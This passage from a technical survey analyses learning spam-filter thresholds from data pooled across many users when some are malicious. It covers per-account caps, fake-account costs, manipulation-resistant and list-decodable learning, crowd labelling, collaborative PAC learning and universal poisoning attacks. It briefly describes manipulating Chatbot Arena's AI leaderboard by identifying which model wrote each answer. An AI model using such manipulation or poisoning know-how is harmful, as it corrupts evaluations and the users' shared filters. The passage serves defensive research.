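| Cap per account | Bad examples | Honest examples kept | Honest examples needed for 1% error | Error guaranteed |
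|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 900 | 1,050 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 25 | 4,500 | 3,500 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 100 | 15,000 | 11,800 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 250 | 21,000 | 27,700 | 1.3% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 66,000 | 258,000 | 3.9% |

A cap of one leaves too little data to rule out an unlucky sample. A cap of 500 keeps every honest example, but the guarantee is far worse because only 100 honest users can send as many examples as each malicious account. Without a cap, there is no guarantee. Any cap from two to 34 meets the 1% target, and between five and 25 the choice hardly matters.

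*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studies Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes, and recommends setting the cap at a quantile of ordinary users' activity, such as the median. In the example the median is 25, which works. At least half the honest users reach a cap set at their median, so the left-hand side of the condition is at least half their number. The median therefore satisfies the condition whenever the provider has at least twice as many honest users as it would need if all of them reached the cap.

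The median is harder to justify as the cap when most users send a single example. The cap is then one, and a provider with few users may do better with a higher one.

*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) studies the same choice in federated learning, where users' devices train on their own data and a server combines the results. The server usually gives more weight to devices with more data, but it has to rely on the amounts they report. The paper's method replaces each reported amount n_i with min(n_i, U). If a fraction α of the devices is assumed to be malicious, U is the largest cap for which the fraction α with the largest reported amounts holds no more of the total weight than the learning method can tolerate from malicious devices.

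A pooled threshold learner can tolerate a malicious share of up to 0.99% of the data, the Kearns–Li limit. Their rule then gives a cap of 40 for each of the 900 users in the example. This cap is slightly too high because the rule limits the malicious share but leaves no margin for an unlucky sample.

Experiments by Portnoy and colleagues show that a cap can be too high or too low. They trained one model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaker's lines on a separate device, and another to recognise handwritten digits. When a single attacker claimed to hold ten million examples and the server accepted the claim, accuracy fell quickly, even if the server combined the results with a median or a trimmed mean, which are meant to resist outliers. Ignoring the declared amounts removed the attacker's advantage but reduced accuracy when everyone was honest. Truncated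 weights were about as accurate as full weights without an attack, and they also withstood the attacks when combined with the median or trimmed mean.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) presents a more recent method, which learns the clients' weights during training but caps each one. The cap can be one divided by the number of honest clients. Since the weights must add up to one, the server then has to spread them over at least that many clients, but it can still exclude every malicious one. In tests with ten clients, four of them malicious, the malicious clients' weights soon became negligible.

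A cap also biases the pooled data when honest agents differ from one another. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) analyses limits on how much each user can add to a count. Part of the resulting bias is inversely proportional to the limit, and a lower limit is acceptable when users' data are similar. In the present model, all honest agents draw from the same D, so discarding an honest agent's examples above the cap reduces the amount of data without biasing it.

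### Fake accounts

All of these calculations are based on the number of accounts, and one person can open several. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, gave this attack its name. He argued that a network cannot prevent it under realistic conditions without a central authority to certify identities. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the network checks newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each check and create as many identities as it likes.

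Douceur also worked out that if each attacker controls g identities, a system that can withstand a fraction φ of bad identities can withstand only a fraction φ/g of bad participants. For the threshold learner, t becomes gt. If each of the five attackers in the running example opens ten accounts, the cap of 20 examples per account allows 1,000 bad examples, and the provider needs about 105,000 honest ones instead of 11,800.

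A mail provider is a central authority and can ask for a phone number or some other proof of identity. The effect of a cap then depends on the price of an account. In the leaderboard study's formula, an attack that needs K actions under a cap of b per account requires K/b accounts, rounded up, each at the going price. Without a cap or other defences, one account would have been enough to manipulate Chatbot Arena, at a total cost of about $440, nearly all of it for building a tool to recognise which model had written an answer.

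To threaten an error target of ε, attackers need roughly ε times as many accounts as there are honest users, again counting each user below the cap as a fraction of a user. With a cap of 20, the 900 users in the table count as 750, so eight fake accounts are enough. With a cap of 500, the same users count as 132, so two fake accounts are enough.

Fake accounts are cheap in many countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports a year of prices for the text-message verifications needed to open them. A verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Eight accounts would therefore cost about $39 in Japan and $2 in the United States. If the provider had ten million honest users who all reached the cap, the attackers would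 need about 100,000 accounts, costing around $490,000 in Japan or $26,000 in the United States.

Even these estimates can be too high if they assume that every account needs its own phone number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the cost when several accounts share one. If a number costs K and supports s accounts, each with other costs of c, the attacker pays K/s + c per account instead of K + c. Using published prices for Google accounts from 2013 and 2014, the paper calculates that a separate number for every account would cost an attacker at least 14.6 cents per account. Sharing each number among five accounts lowers this to between 3.4 and 9 cents, depending on the price of a SIM card, so an estimate that ignores sharing is 1.6 to 4.3 times too high.

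They favour limiting the number of accounts per phone number. At the lowest SIM price, only a limit of one removes the attacker's saving, while at the highest a limit of three is enough. Neither limit raises the price for an honest person who wants one account, although families who share a phone may suffer. Higher fees per account do raise that price. At the highest SIM price, fees that reduce the overestimate to a factor of 1.2 would more than double what an honest user pays.

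Maleki and colleagues also examined Tor, an anonymity network run on volunteers' servers. In 2023, Tor raised the limit on how many servers it accepts from one internet address. In the researchers' model, raising the limit from two to eight reduced the cost of one kind of attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a server.

A mail provider could go further and cap the examples from each phone number instead of each account. Five accounts on one number would then count as a single agent, with 20 examples between them. This would not have stopped the spammers who voted "not spam" from hijacked accounts, because those accounts already belonged to real users. Hijacking also turns an honest agent into a malicious one, so the provider loses good examples and gains bad ones.

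## Learning when most agents may be malicious, 2014 to 2017

If at least half the agents are malicious, no learner can guarantee a good cut-off, even if every agent sends millions of examples and the learner knows who sent each one.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 users are malicious and every message has score 1. Half the users mark all their messages as spam, and the other half mark all theirs "not spam". The provider would receive the same data whether θ* = 1 and the second group is lying or θ* = 2 and the first group is lying. Any deterministic filter is therefore wrong about every message in one of the two cases, and more data doesn't help because it repeats the same split. A filter that decides by tossing a fair coin is wrong half the time in both cases.

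The attack works for any distribution D and any pair of thresholds. The malicious agents draw scores from D, as honest agents do, but label them with the wrong threshold of the pair. If they outnumber the honest agents, the extra malicious agents can send the same examples whichever threshold is correct. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) describes the same symmetry for estimating an average, where the fake half of the data can be a shifted copy of the real half.

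Researchers avoided this limit by changing the task or giving the learner extra information. In the examples below, 600 of 1,000 users are malicious unless stated otherwise.

### Counting only honest users' mistakes

Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, studied a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. He compared the payoff of a group of honest users with what they would get by dealing only with each other. If each payoff lies between −ρ and ρ, the group's payoff under his protocol falls short of this benchmark by at most order ρ(Nn²)^(1/3) over n proposed dealings, however many of the N users are dishonest. He also proved that no protocol can guarantee a shortfall below order ρ√(Nn).

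Two years later, *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) studied a problem that includes threshold learning. In each round, one user receives a message, and the learner, knowing which user it is, picks one of H candidate cut-offs. The user then reports a label, which the learner can use to score every candidate. Honest users report the true label, but malicious users can report any label.

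An honest group's loss is the number of its messages that the learner misfiles. Its regret is that loss minus the number of messages that the best single cut-off for the group would have misfiled. Mistakes on malicious users' messages do not count. The messages need not come from any distribution D, so the guarantee also covers mail that changes over time.

With exact labels, a short argument shows why the learner can still succeed when most users are malicious. It uses "specialists", an older idea that Christiano builds on. A specialist is a candidate cut-off paired with a group of users, and it votes only on that group's messages. The learner creates a specialist for every possible pair, H · 2^N in all, gives them equal weights that add up to 1, and follows the weighted majority of those that vote.

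Whenever a user reports a mistake, the learner takes all the weight from the specialists that voted for the wrong label and shares it among those that voted for the right one, in proportion to their weights. If none voted for the right label, the learner leaves the weights unchanged, so the total weight is always 1.

Now consider the specialist that pairs θ* with exactly the honest users. It never votes on a malicious user's message, so false reports cannot change its weight. Each time the learner misfiles an honest user's message, this specialist was on the losing side of the vote, so its weight at least doubles. It starts at 1/(H · 2^N) and cannot exceed 1, so

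mistakes on honest users' messages ≤ N + log₂ H.

For 1,000 users and the 1,002 threshold rules on whole-number scores, the limit is 1,009 mistakes, however many messages arrive. If 400 users are honest, that is about 2.5 mistakes per honest user. The same method makes at most nine mistakes for a user who learns alone, and at most nine in total for a group whose members know that all of them are honest. Not knowing whom to trust therefore adds up to one mistake per user, counting both honest and malicious users. If the learner knows that only ten users are malicious, it needs far fewer specialists and the limit falls to 87.

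No computer could store 2^1000 specialists, so Christiano's algorithm learns separately, for each cut-off, whether that cut-off should vote or abstain for each user. It keeps a small learner for every pair of a cut-off and a user. The learner shifts towards voting if the cut-off has done better for that user than the algorithm as a whole. In the example, this takes about a million weights.

His proof also covers noisy labels. Call the algorithm's loss minus a cut-off's loss, over some set of rounds, the cut-off's lead. The proof combines two facts:

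- In the rounds where a cut-off votes, its lead is at most order √(n log H). A larger lead would have given it enough weight to control the algorithm's choices.
- That lead is at least the cut-off's lead on honest users' messages, minus order √(nN). Voting for exactly the honest users was one of the available options. Over b messages, each two-option learner falls short of its better option by order √b, and N of them together fall short by N√b, which is √(nN).

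For the cut-off that suits the honest users best, the lead on their messages is their regret. It is therefore at most order √(n log H) + √(nN), or equivalently

regret ≤ order √(n(log H + N)).

The bound holds for every group of users at once, so the algorithm does not need to identify the honest users. In the example with two equal camps, it learns to file one camp's mail as spam and deliver the other's, so whichever camp is honest gets the filter it wants.

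The cost is still considerable. Christiano gives a sharper bound for a malicious majority, when honest users receive their proportional share of the messages. Over b messages each, their average regret is of order

√(b(log H/(N − t) + log(1/(1 − α)))).

Ignoring constants and smaller terms, each honest user needs about 9,300 messages to bring average regret down to 1% of messages. A user learning alone would need about 69,000, and if the 400 honest users knew each other, each would need only about 170. The malicious majority therefore raises the number of messages each honest user needs about 50-fold, but cooperating still takes far fewer messages than learning alone.

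Christiano's doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), includes a version of the guarantee in which n counts only honest users' messages. This version depends on the number of malicious users but not on how much they send, so it needs no cap on their messages.

The thesis also uses friendships between users. If each user has k friends, the malicious fraction in the bound can be replaced by the fraction of friendships that join an honest user to a malicious one, plus a term of order (log k)/k. If each user has 100 friends and 1% of friendships are of this kind, the replacement is roughly 0.06, compared with a malicious fraction of 0.6. Fake accounts therefore help an attacker much less if honest users do not befriend them.

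The paper also considers missing feedback. People seldom open their spam folders, so a provider may never learn the true label of a message it filed there. Christiano shows that when there are two possible actions, such as delivering a message and filing it as spam, missing feedback worsens the bound by only a constant factor. When users choose among many options and report only on the one they tried, he proves that sharing data barely helps in the worst case.

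None of this produces a single cut-off that the provider could give a newcomer. With two equal camps, the provider still cannot tell which one the newcomer would agree with.

### A short list of cut-offs

The provider could instead keep both answers. In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, the learner returns several classifiers, at least one of which must have error at most ε. Charikar and colleagues showed how to do this for a broad family of estimation problems. To estimate an average in many dimensions, for example, they need a list of length on the order of 1/(1 − α), where 1 − α is the honest fraction of the data.

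They point out that their general bound is not useful for linear classifiers, because a rule that ignores the data also satisfies it. For thresholds with exact labels, a direct argument gives a list of at most 1/(1 − α) cut-offs.

The learner applies the smallest-positive rule to each agent's examples separately and sorts the N resulting cut-offs. It then takes the cut-offs at positions N − t, 2(N − t) and so on. With 400 honest agents out of 1,000, these are the 400th and 800th cut-offs.

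Suppose each honest agent has sent enough examples for its own cut-off to have error at most ε. All N − t honest cut-offs then lie between θ* and the point u from the clean proof. This interval may also contain malicious cut-offs, so it covers at least N − t consecutive positions in the sorted order. Any run of that length contains one of the selected positions, so at least one cut-off on the list has error at most ε.

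The list has N/(N − t) entries, rounded down, and no learner can always succeed with a shorter list. The malicious agents can split into groups as large as the honest one, each supplying data that fits a different threshold. A shorter list must leave out at least one group's threshold, and that group could be the honest one. The list has two entries when 40% of agents are honest and ten when 10% are. With an honest majority it has one, as in ordinary learning.

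About 900 examples per user are enough for all 400 honest cut-offs to be good with probability 95%. If the provider takes the 334th and 668th cut-offs instead, only 334 of the honest cut-offs have to be good, and about 200 examples per user are enough. That is 80,000 honest examples in total, compared with 299 in the clean case. Recruiting more users at the same honest fraction hardly reduces the number of examples needed from each user. With a million users, this method still needs about 180 from each.

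The provider cannot get those examples by taking only a few from each of many users. Suppose each user sends one message, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The 400 honest users label theirs correctly. The 600 malicious users can label about 100 of theirs correctly and the rest wrongly, varying the number slightly so that the labels look like 1,000 independent coin tosses. The provider then learns nothing about θ*. Each cut-off on its list is accurate enough for at most 2% of the possible values of θ*, so the list needs at least 48 cut-offs to include a good one 95% of the time.

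The sorting argument also depends on exact labels. With noisy labels, two cut-offs that are far apart can be almost equally good, so honest agents' cut-offs may not be close together.

### Choosing from the list with trusted examples

Charikar and colleagues also proposed the semi-verified model, in which the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a few carefully checked examples. They expect on the order of log L checked examples to be enough to choose among L candidates. For thresholds, whether that many are enough depends on who chooses the examples.

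If the provider can choose which messages an expert labels, it needs at most log₂ L labels, rounded up, which is one label for a list of two candidates and four for a list of ten. The good cut-off on the list lies at or just above θ*, so the provider looks for the smallest candidate that is not below θ*. It asks the expert about a message whose score equals the middle candidate. If the expert says "spam", θ* is at or below that score; otherwise, θ* is above it. Each answer eliminates about half the remaining candidates.

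Trusted examples drawn at random from D are far less useful. The provider can reject every candidate cut-off that would mark a trusted legitimate message as spam, then use the smallest one left. The good cut-off is never rejected, so the choice is never too high. It can still be too low unless a trusted message falls in the interval of probability mass ε just below θ*. Getting at least one such message with probability 95% takes 299 trusted messages, however long the list of candidates is.

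With 299 trusted examples, the provider could have learned the threshold without any users, so in the worst case, using a random trusted sample to choose among the candidates doesn't reduce the number of trusted examples needed. Fewer are needed when the candidates are far apart. For example, if two of them disagree on a fifth of all messages, 15 trusted examples are enough. The reduction is more dependable for richer classes, because learning from trusted data alone takes order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, while choosing from a list takes order log(L/δ)/ε.

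### Paying a crowd for labels

A provider that pays people to label messages has more control, because it chooses both the messages and who labels them. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) analysed this setting in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*. They assumed a large pool of labellers, some of whom are always right while the rest may answer in any way. The messages are genuine draws from D, so a malicious labeller can corrupt only the labels.

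Suppose 70% of labellers are perfect. The obvious method is to draw enough messages to learn the threshold and label each by majority vote. With 368 messages, about 85 votes on each make every majority correct with high probability, which takes about 31,000 votes in total. The number of votes per message has to grow with the number of messages, because a single wrong label can ruin the result.

Another method learns thresholds from far fewer labels. The provider sorts the 368 messages by score and finds the lowest-scoring spam message by repeated halving, which takes nine questions. With 45 labellers per question, the method needs 405 labels and meets the usual targets. If every labeller were perfect, it would need only nine.

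Most classes of classifier have no such ordering. For these, Awasthi and colleagues proved that if a majority of the labellers, such as 70%, are always correct, the learner needs only a constant number of labels per example on average, and each person needs to label only one example. Their method trains three classifiers, each with an error of about ½√ε, and takes their majority vote. Training for the second concentrates on the first one's mistakes, and the third is trained on items where the first two disagree. If each has error p on the kind of items it was trained on, the vote has error at most 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.7% for p = 5%.

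Each of the three classifiers needs far fewer carefully checked labels than a single classifier with error ε would. The learner finds the first classifier's mistakes with few answers by asking one labeller at a time about an item and dropping the item as soon as most of the answers agree with the classifier. If the classifier was right, this takes at most 2.5 answers on average.

When only 40% of labellers are perfect, a majority vote can be wrong, so the learner also needs an expert. If more than 60% of the labellers give the same answer, at least one of them must be perfect, so the answer is right. If neither answer has more than 60% of the votes, the learner asks the expert and dismisses everyone who was wrong. This removes at least 40% of the labellers, and at least two-thirds of those who remain are perfect.

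In general, the method of Awasthi and colleagues needs at most 2/(1 − α) expert answers, where 1 − α is the fraction of people in the pool who label perfectly. For a fixed fraction, the number of crowd labels is of order 1/(1 − α) times the clean sample size. Unlike the list method, this method does not require every honest person to label hundreds of messages.

Honest people also make mistakes. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* mentions a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The paper replaces the perfect labellers with careless ones, who have a small probability of mislabelling any given item. Dismissing people who answer incorrectly then removes some honest labellers too, so the proof requires the careless error rate to be below one-sixteenth of the honest fraction, or 2.5% if 40% are honest. For a fixed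 honest fraction and error rate, the learner still needs only a constant number of expert answers, and the number of labels it needs is a constant multiple of the number needed with clean data.

In the same paper, the learner reduces the number of labels further by asking workers which of two items is more likely to be positive. It uses the answers to sort the items, then finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the sorted list. In the mail example, the scores already provide the order, so these comparisons are unnecessary.

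Awasthi and colleagues also considered a pool with no perfect labellers, in which a majority (the good labellers) have error at most ε and the rest (the bad ones) have error at least 4ε. Two good labellers disagree on at most 2ε of the items, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least 3ε. The learner can therefore link pairs whose measured disagreement is below 2.5ε, and the largest linked group consists of the good labellers. This takes order log(N/δ)/ε labels per labeller on average. The good labellers' labels may still not fit any single threshold, so the learner still has to learn from noisy labels.

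## Honest agents with different data, 2017 and 2018

Honest users receive different kinds of mail. A shop owner may get hundreds of invoices with middling scores, while a student gets almost none. Even if the same cut-off is correct for both, a filter that misfiles only 1% of all mail could misfile most of the shop owner's mail.

In *Collaborative PAC Learning* (2017), Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues studied this problem for honest agents. Agent i draws examples from its own distribution D_i, and the same true classifier labels every agent's examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must achieve an error of at most ε on every D_i. It chooses how many examples to draw from each agent and can go back for more. They had in mind branches of a department store, each of which can use its own classifier, and hospitals with different patients, which would want a common one. They defined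 the overhead as the total number of examples divided by the number needed for a single distribution. Learning separately for N agents has an overhead of about N.

### When every agent is honest

Their method for separate classifiers works in rounds. The learner draws examples from randomly chosen agents and fits a classifier whose error, averaged over the agents, is at most ε/4. At least half the agents must then have an error of at most ε/2, or the average would be higher. The learner tests the classifier on fresh examples from each agent, gives it to the agents for whom it does well, and repeats the process with the rest. After about log₂ N rounds, every agent has a classifier. Each round uses one ordinary sample plus the test examples, so the overhead is of order ln N, as long as N is at most of the order of the VC dimension d.

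A common classifier is harder to find, because a classifier from a late round may be bad for agents who left early. Blum and colleagues therefore kept testing every agent and took a majority vote over all the rounds, with an overhead of order (ln N)². *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, 2018) independently reduced the overhead to order ln N. Chen and colleagues' method doubles an agent's weight each time a classifier fails that agent's test, so later samples contain more of the agent's data.

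Thresholds gain much less from sharing, because d is only 1. Suppose a fraction q of one agent's messages have score 1, where q is slightly more than ε. Every other message, from any agent, has score 0. The cut-off θ* is again either 1 or 2. A deterministic learner that has seen only zeros must draw 299 examples from every agent before it stops. If it draws fewer from one agent, that agent may be the one whose messages sometimes have score 1, and the learner then fails too often for one of the two cut-offs.

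Drawing 299 examples from each agent is also enough, and it gives a single cut-off that works for all of them. The learner pools the examples and applies the smallest-positive rule. For each agent i, let u_i be the upper end of the stretch just above θ* that has mass ε under D_i. (An agent with too little mail above θ* to have such a stretch has error below ε whatever cut-off the rule picks.) With probability 95%, at least one of the 299 examples from the agent with the smallest u_i falls in that agent's stretch. The pooled cut-off is then no higher than any agent's u_i, so its error is at most ε for every agent.

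A thousand honest agents therefore need 299,000 examples. Learning separately would take 986,000, because each of the thousand runs would have to fail with probability at most δ/1,000. Sharing avoids this increase, which is logarithmic in N, but the overhead is still exactly N.

The tests need many more examples when labels are noisy. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) studied honest sources whose labels are wrong at a bounded rate. A learner with a single source then needs only order 1/ε examples. They proved that a learner with N sources needs order N/ε² examples unless it treats each source separately. The extra examples are needed to certify that a classifier is close to the best one. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, for example, even a perfect filter disagrees with about 10% of them, and it takes many examples to tell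 10% from 11%. For thresholds, learning from each source separately therefore takes fewer examples when ε is small.

### One malicious agent rules out a common cut-off

Mingda Qiao, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, added malicious agents the following year in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018). In this model, up to a fraction α of the agents are malicious and may answer each request with any example they like. They may collude, and they may know what the honest agents have already sent. The learner decides how many examples to draw from each agent, with no cap. It must output a classifier for every agent, but only the honest agents' classifiers have to be good, because a malicious agent could refuse to reveal anything about its distribution and no learner could then guarantee it a good classifier.

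Qiao proved that a common classifier is impossible in this model even if only one agent is malicious. He stated the result for classes with d of at least 2, but his proof works for any two classifiers that disagree on one item and agree on another, such as the two mail filters.

Suppose Alice and Bob receive only messages with score 1, and the other 998 users receive only messages with score 0. Alice marks all her mail as spam, and Bob marks all of his as "not spam". If θ* = 1, Alice is honest and Bob is malicious, and if θ* = 2, the reverse is true. The provider sees the same data in both cases, no matter how much it collects. A filter shared by all users must give score 1 a single label, so in one of the two cases it mislabels every message received by whichever of Alice and Bob is honest.

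The problem arises because 998 of the 999 honest users know nothing about score 1. The limit on learning with a malicious majority does not explain it, since only one of the 1,000 users is malicious. Separate filters solve the problem, since Alice's can mark score 1 as spam while Bob's does not.

A provider that uses one cut-off for everyone can still limit how many honest users it serves badly. Suppose it draws 1,055 examples from each of 1,000 users and picks the cut-off that fits the most users' data completely. The true cut-off fits every honest user's data, so the chosen one fails to fit the data of at most t users. With probability 95%, its error is at most 1% for every honest user whose data it fits, so at most t honest users are badly served. No method can guarantee fewer, because t malicious users can do to t honest users what Bob does to Alice.

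### Qiao's algorithm

Qiao's algorithm for separate classifiers also works in rounds. While the malicious agents can make up at most a tenth of the agents still waiting, each round has these steps:

1. Draw an equal number of examples from every waiting agent.
2. Go through all the groups that contain at least nine-tenths of the waiting agents until some classifier fits all of a group's data.
3. Test that classifier on fresh examples from each waiting agent. An agent leaves with the classifier if it mislabels at most a share 3ε/4 of them.

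The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the honest agents form such a group. The group it finds may include malicious agents, but they do little harm, since the classifier must also fit the data of every honest member. At least four-fifths of the waiting agents are honest members of the group. The algorithm draws enough examples to keep the classifier's average error on these agents at or below ε/10, so its error is at most ε/2 for at least four-fifths of them, and they pass the test. At least 64% of the waiting agents therefore leave in each round.

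The malicious agents can influence which group the search finds after seeing the honest data, so the guarantee must hold for every possible group of honest agents at once. With G agents waiting, there are up to 2^G such groups, and the logarithm of this number adds on the order of G/ε examples to the round.

Once malicious agents could make up more than a tenth of those waiting, the learner stops sharing and learns separately for each remaining agent. With 1,000 agents, ten of them malicious, this happens after at most three rounds, when fewer than 100 agents remain. If more than a tenth of the agents are malicious from the start, the learner never shares. Honest agents are safe even when they are a small minority, because each one's own data is enough to learn from.

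The total number of examples is at most of order

(d ln(1/ε)/ε) · (αN + ln N) + N ln(N/δ)/ε.

The ln N term comes from the shared rounds, and the αN term comes from the agents left at the end. The last term comes mainly from the tests.

Qiao also proved that the αN term is unavoidable for some classes. In his example, only one honest agent has informative data, and the other honest agents see a single item whose label everyone knows. Each malicious agent picks a classifier at random and behaves exactly as the informative agent would if that classifier were the true one. The learner cannot tell the informative agent from the t malicious ones, so it has to learn a good classifier for each of these t + 1 agents. That takes order d/ε examples per agent, or order αNd/ε in total.

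Blum and colleagues had already shown that an overhead of order ln N is unavoidable when N is comparable to d, even with honest agents. In that range, for fixed ε and δ, Qiao's algorithm is optimal up to a constant factor. Outside that range, the upper and lower bounds can differ greatly.

### The result for thresholds

The table compares the formulas for 1,000 agents, ten of them malicious, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. It leaves out constant factors, so its values are useful mainly for comparing columns.

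| VC dimension d | Each agent separately | Qiao's algorithm | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | 1.0 million | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 5.6 million | 1.1 million | 5-fold |
| 100 | 47 million | 1.8 million | 27-fold |
| 1,000 | 462 million | 8.8 million | 53-fold |

For thresholds, the bound for Qiao's algorithm shows no gain from sharing. The small saving in the top row appears only because the general formula for separate learning includes a term d ln(1/ε) that the smallest-positive rule does not need. Without that term, separate learning needs N ln(N/δ)/ε, or 990,000 examples, slightly fewer than the bound for Qiao's algorithm. The testing term in that bound is as large as the total number of examples needed to learn separately.

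A rule designed for thresholds does save some examples. The learner draws m examples from each agent and records the lowest score among that agent's positive examples. Let c be the (t + 1)th lowest of these recorded scores. At most t agents can have reported a positive example below θ*, so c is never below θ*. The learner then gives each agent a cut-off equal to the lower of c and the agent's own recorded score.

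To see when this works, take the t + 1 honest agents with the smallest values of u_i, and suppose each has an example in its own stretch. Their own scores then give them good cut-offs. All t + 1 scores are also at or below the u_i of every other honest agent, so c is too, and it is a good cut-off for those agents. The rule therefore fails with probability at most (t + 1)(1 − ε)^m, and it is enough to draw

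m ≥ ln((t + 1)/δ)/ε

examples from each agent. (If fewer than t + 1 honest agents have such a stretch, the same bound holds.)

With ten malicious agents among 1,000, this comes to 537 examples per agent, compared with 299 if all were honest and 986 if each learned separately. With a hundred malicious agents, it is 758. The differences between the agents' data alone multiply the total by 1,000, so they increase the number of examples a threshold learner needs far more than the malicious agents do.

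Some growth with t is probably unavoidable. If t honest agents are the only ones who receive score 1, and t malicious agents imitate them with the opposite label, then an honest agent whose sample misses score 1 gets no usable help from the others. As t grows, at least one of these honest agents is more likely to have a sample that misses score 1.

### Is the saving out of reach for fast algorithms?

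Qiao's search through groups is too slow to be practical. With 1,000 agents, there are about 10^140 groups of 900 or more. If the number of malicious agents, t, stays fixed as N grows, the learner can instead try every possible set of malicious agents. For t = 2 and 1,000 agents, there are only 499,500 such sets. Qiao conjectured that when t grows as any power of N, however small, any learner that fits classifiers only polynomially many times has an overhead close to N, about the same as without sharing.

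Qiao's evidence came from the well-known hard problem of finding cliques in a graph. A clique is a set of points that are all linked to one another. Here each point is an agent, and two agents are linked whenever their labels do not contradict each other. If conflicts arise only between pairs of agents, a group with consistent data is a clique. Qiao cited a 2006 theorem by David Zuckerman on how hard it is to find even a fairly small clique in a graph known to contain a large one.

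Thresholds avoid this difficulty. The cut-offs compatible with an agent's data form an interval, above its largest negative example and up to its smallest positive one. A group of agents is consistent if their intervals share a point. To find the largest such group, a computer sorts the ends of the N intervals and moves along the line, counting how many intervals cover each point. The networks that make cliques hard to find cannot arise from intervals. For instance, if A conflicts with C, their intervals do not overlap, so any two agents compatible with both must cover the gap between them and are therefore compatible with each other.

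*Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions* (Deng and Qiao, 2024) studies a related problem in which all the agents are honest but follow k different true classifiers. Deciding whether k classifiers can fit all the agents' data is NP-hard for k ≥ 3, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. This result concerns families of classes whose VC dimension grows without limit, so it does not cover thresholds, for which the problem is easy. Each agent's data is consistent with an interval of thresholds. The learner picks the lowest upper end of these intervals, sets aside every agent whose data that threshold fits, and repeats with the remaining agents.

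Deng and Qiao also found faster methods for "2-refutable" classes, in which any dataset that no classifier fits contains two examples that conflict. Thresholds have this property because the conflict is always a positive example at or below a negative one. This property also helps against malicious agents. When two agents' data conflict, at least one of the agents is malicious, so the learner can drop both. This removes at most t honest agents and leaves a group whose data are consistent.

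The conjecture appears to be false even for richer classes, because the learner doesn't need a large consistent group. It can split the waiting agents into 2t groups of nearly equal size and run one round of the 2017 method in each. The t malicious agents can spoil at most t groups, so at least half the groups contain only honest agents. In each of those, at least half the agents pass the test and leave. So roughly a quarter of the waiting agents leave in every round, and once only a few times t agents remain, the learner handles them separately.

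With ten malicious agents among 1,000, the first round uses 20 groups of 50. The learner fits 20 classifiers, and at least 250 agents leave. In general, the learner fits on the order of t ln N classifiers. When N is at most of the order of d, the overhead is also of order t ln N. If t is about √N, this is far below N, contrary to the conjecture. If t is a fixed share of N, the overhead grows in proportion to N, but by the impersonation argument this is also true of slow algorithms.

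### An attack that works on any learner

Qiao's lower bound applies to carefully chosen classes and distributions. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) describes an attack that works against any learning procedure, whatever defences it includes. The agents may again have different distributions. Suppose some bad outcome, such as an error above ε, has probability μ when all the agents are honest. An adversary who controls a suitable fraction α of them can raise this probability to about μ^(1−α). If half the agents are malicious, a probability of 1% becomes about 10%.

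The attack uses only correctly labelled examples. On a malicious agent's turn, the adversary simulates the rest of the learning process with honest data, repeating this until a simulation ends in the bad outcome. The agent then sends the example that this simulation used for its turn. In a weaker version, each malicious agent tampers with only a share p of its examples, and pα replaces α.

This amounts to the fixed-set attack described earlier when the learner uses the smallest-positive rule: malicious agents send correctly labelled but useless messages. If all the agents share one distribution and send the same number of examples, the learner's probability of failure rises from (1 − ε)^n to (1 − ε)^((1−α)n), which equals the bound of Mahloujifar and colleagues. If a tenth of the agents are malicious, a 5% chance of failure rises to 6.7%, and the learner needs about 11% more examples to bring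 it back to 5%.

The universal attack damages this rule less than a single false label does, because the attack has to work against every learner, including those that resist false labels. It works by amplifying a learner's existing chance of failure, so it has no effect on a learner that never fails on honest data, and a learner with a very small μ remains fairly safe unless α is large.

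## Recording who sent each example when labels are exact

A provider with 1,000 users, ten of them malicious, needs 537 examples from each user when honest users receive different kinds of mail. If every honest user's mail comes from the same distribution D, two examples from each user are enough, because each honest user's examples are then evidence about every honest user's mail, and the learner can output a single cut-off for all honest users.

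The learner still has to keep track of who sent each example. Konstantinov and colleagues proved this in 2020 with two lower bounds, for agents who each send exactly b examples with exact labels. The bounds hold even if the adversary is a fixed-set one, controlling a fraction α of the agents. For some distribution D and some true cut-off, each of these statements holds with probability above 1/20:

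- a pooled learner has error above α/(8(1 − α));
- every learner, including an agent-aware one, has error above α/(8b).

If 10% of agents are malicious and each agent sends 20 examples, the bounds are 1.4% and 0.06%. They apply to every class that contains two classifiers that agree on one item and disagree on another, including thresholds. Qiao's impersonation bound also grows with α/b, but it holds only for specially constructed classes.

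### Matching examples and matching agents

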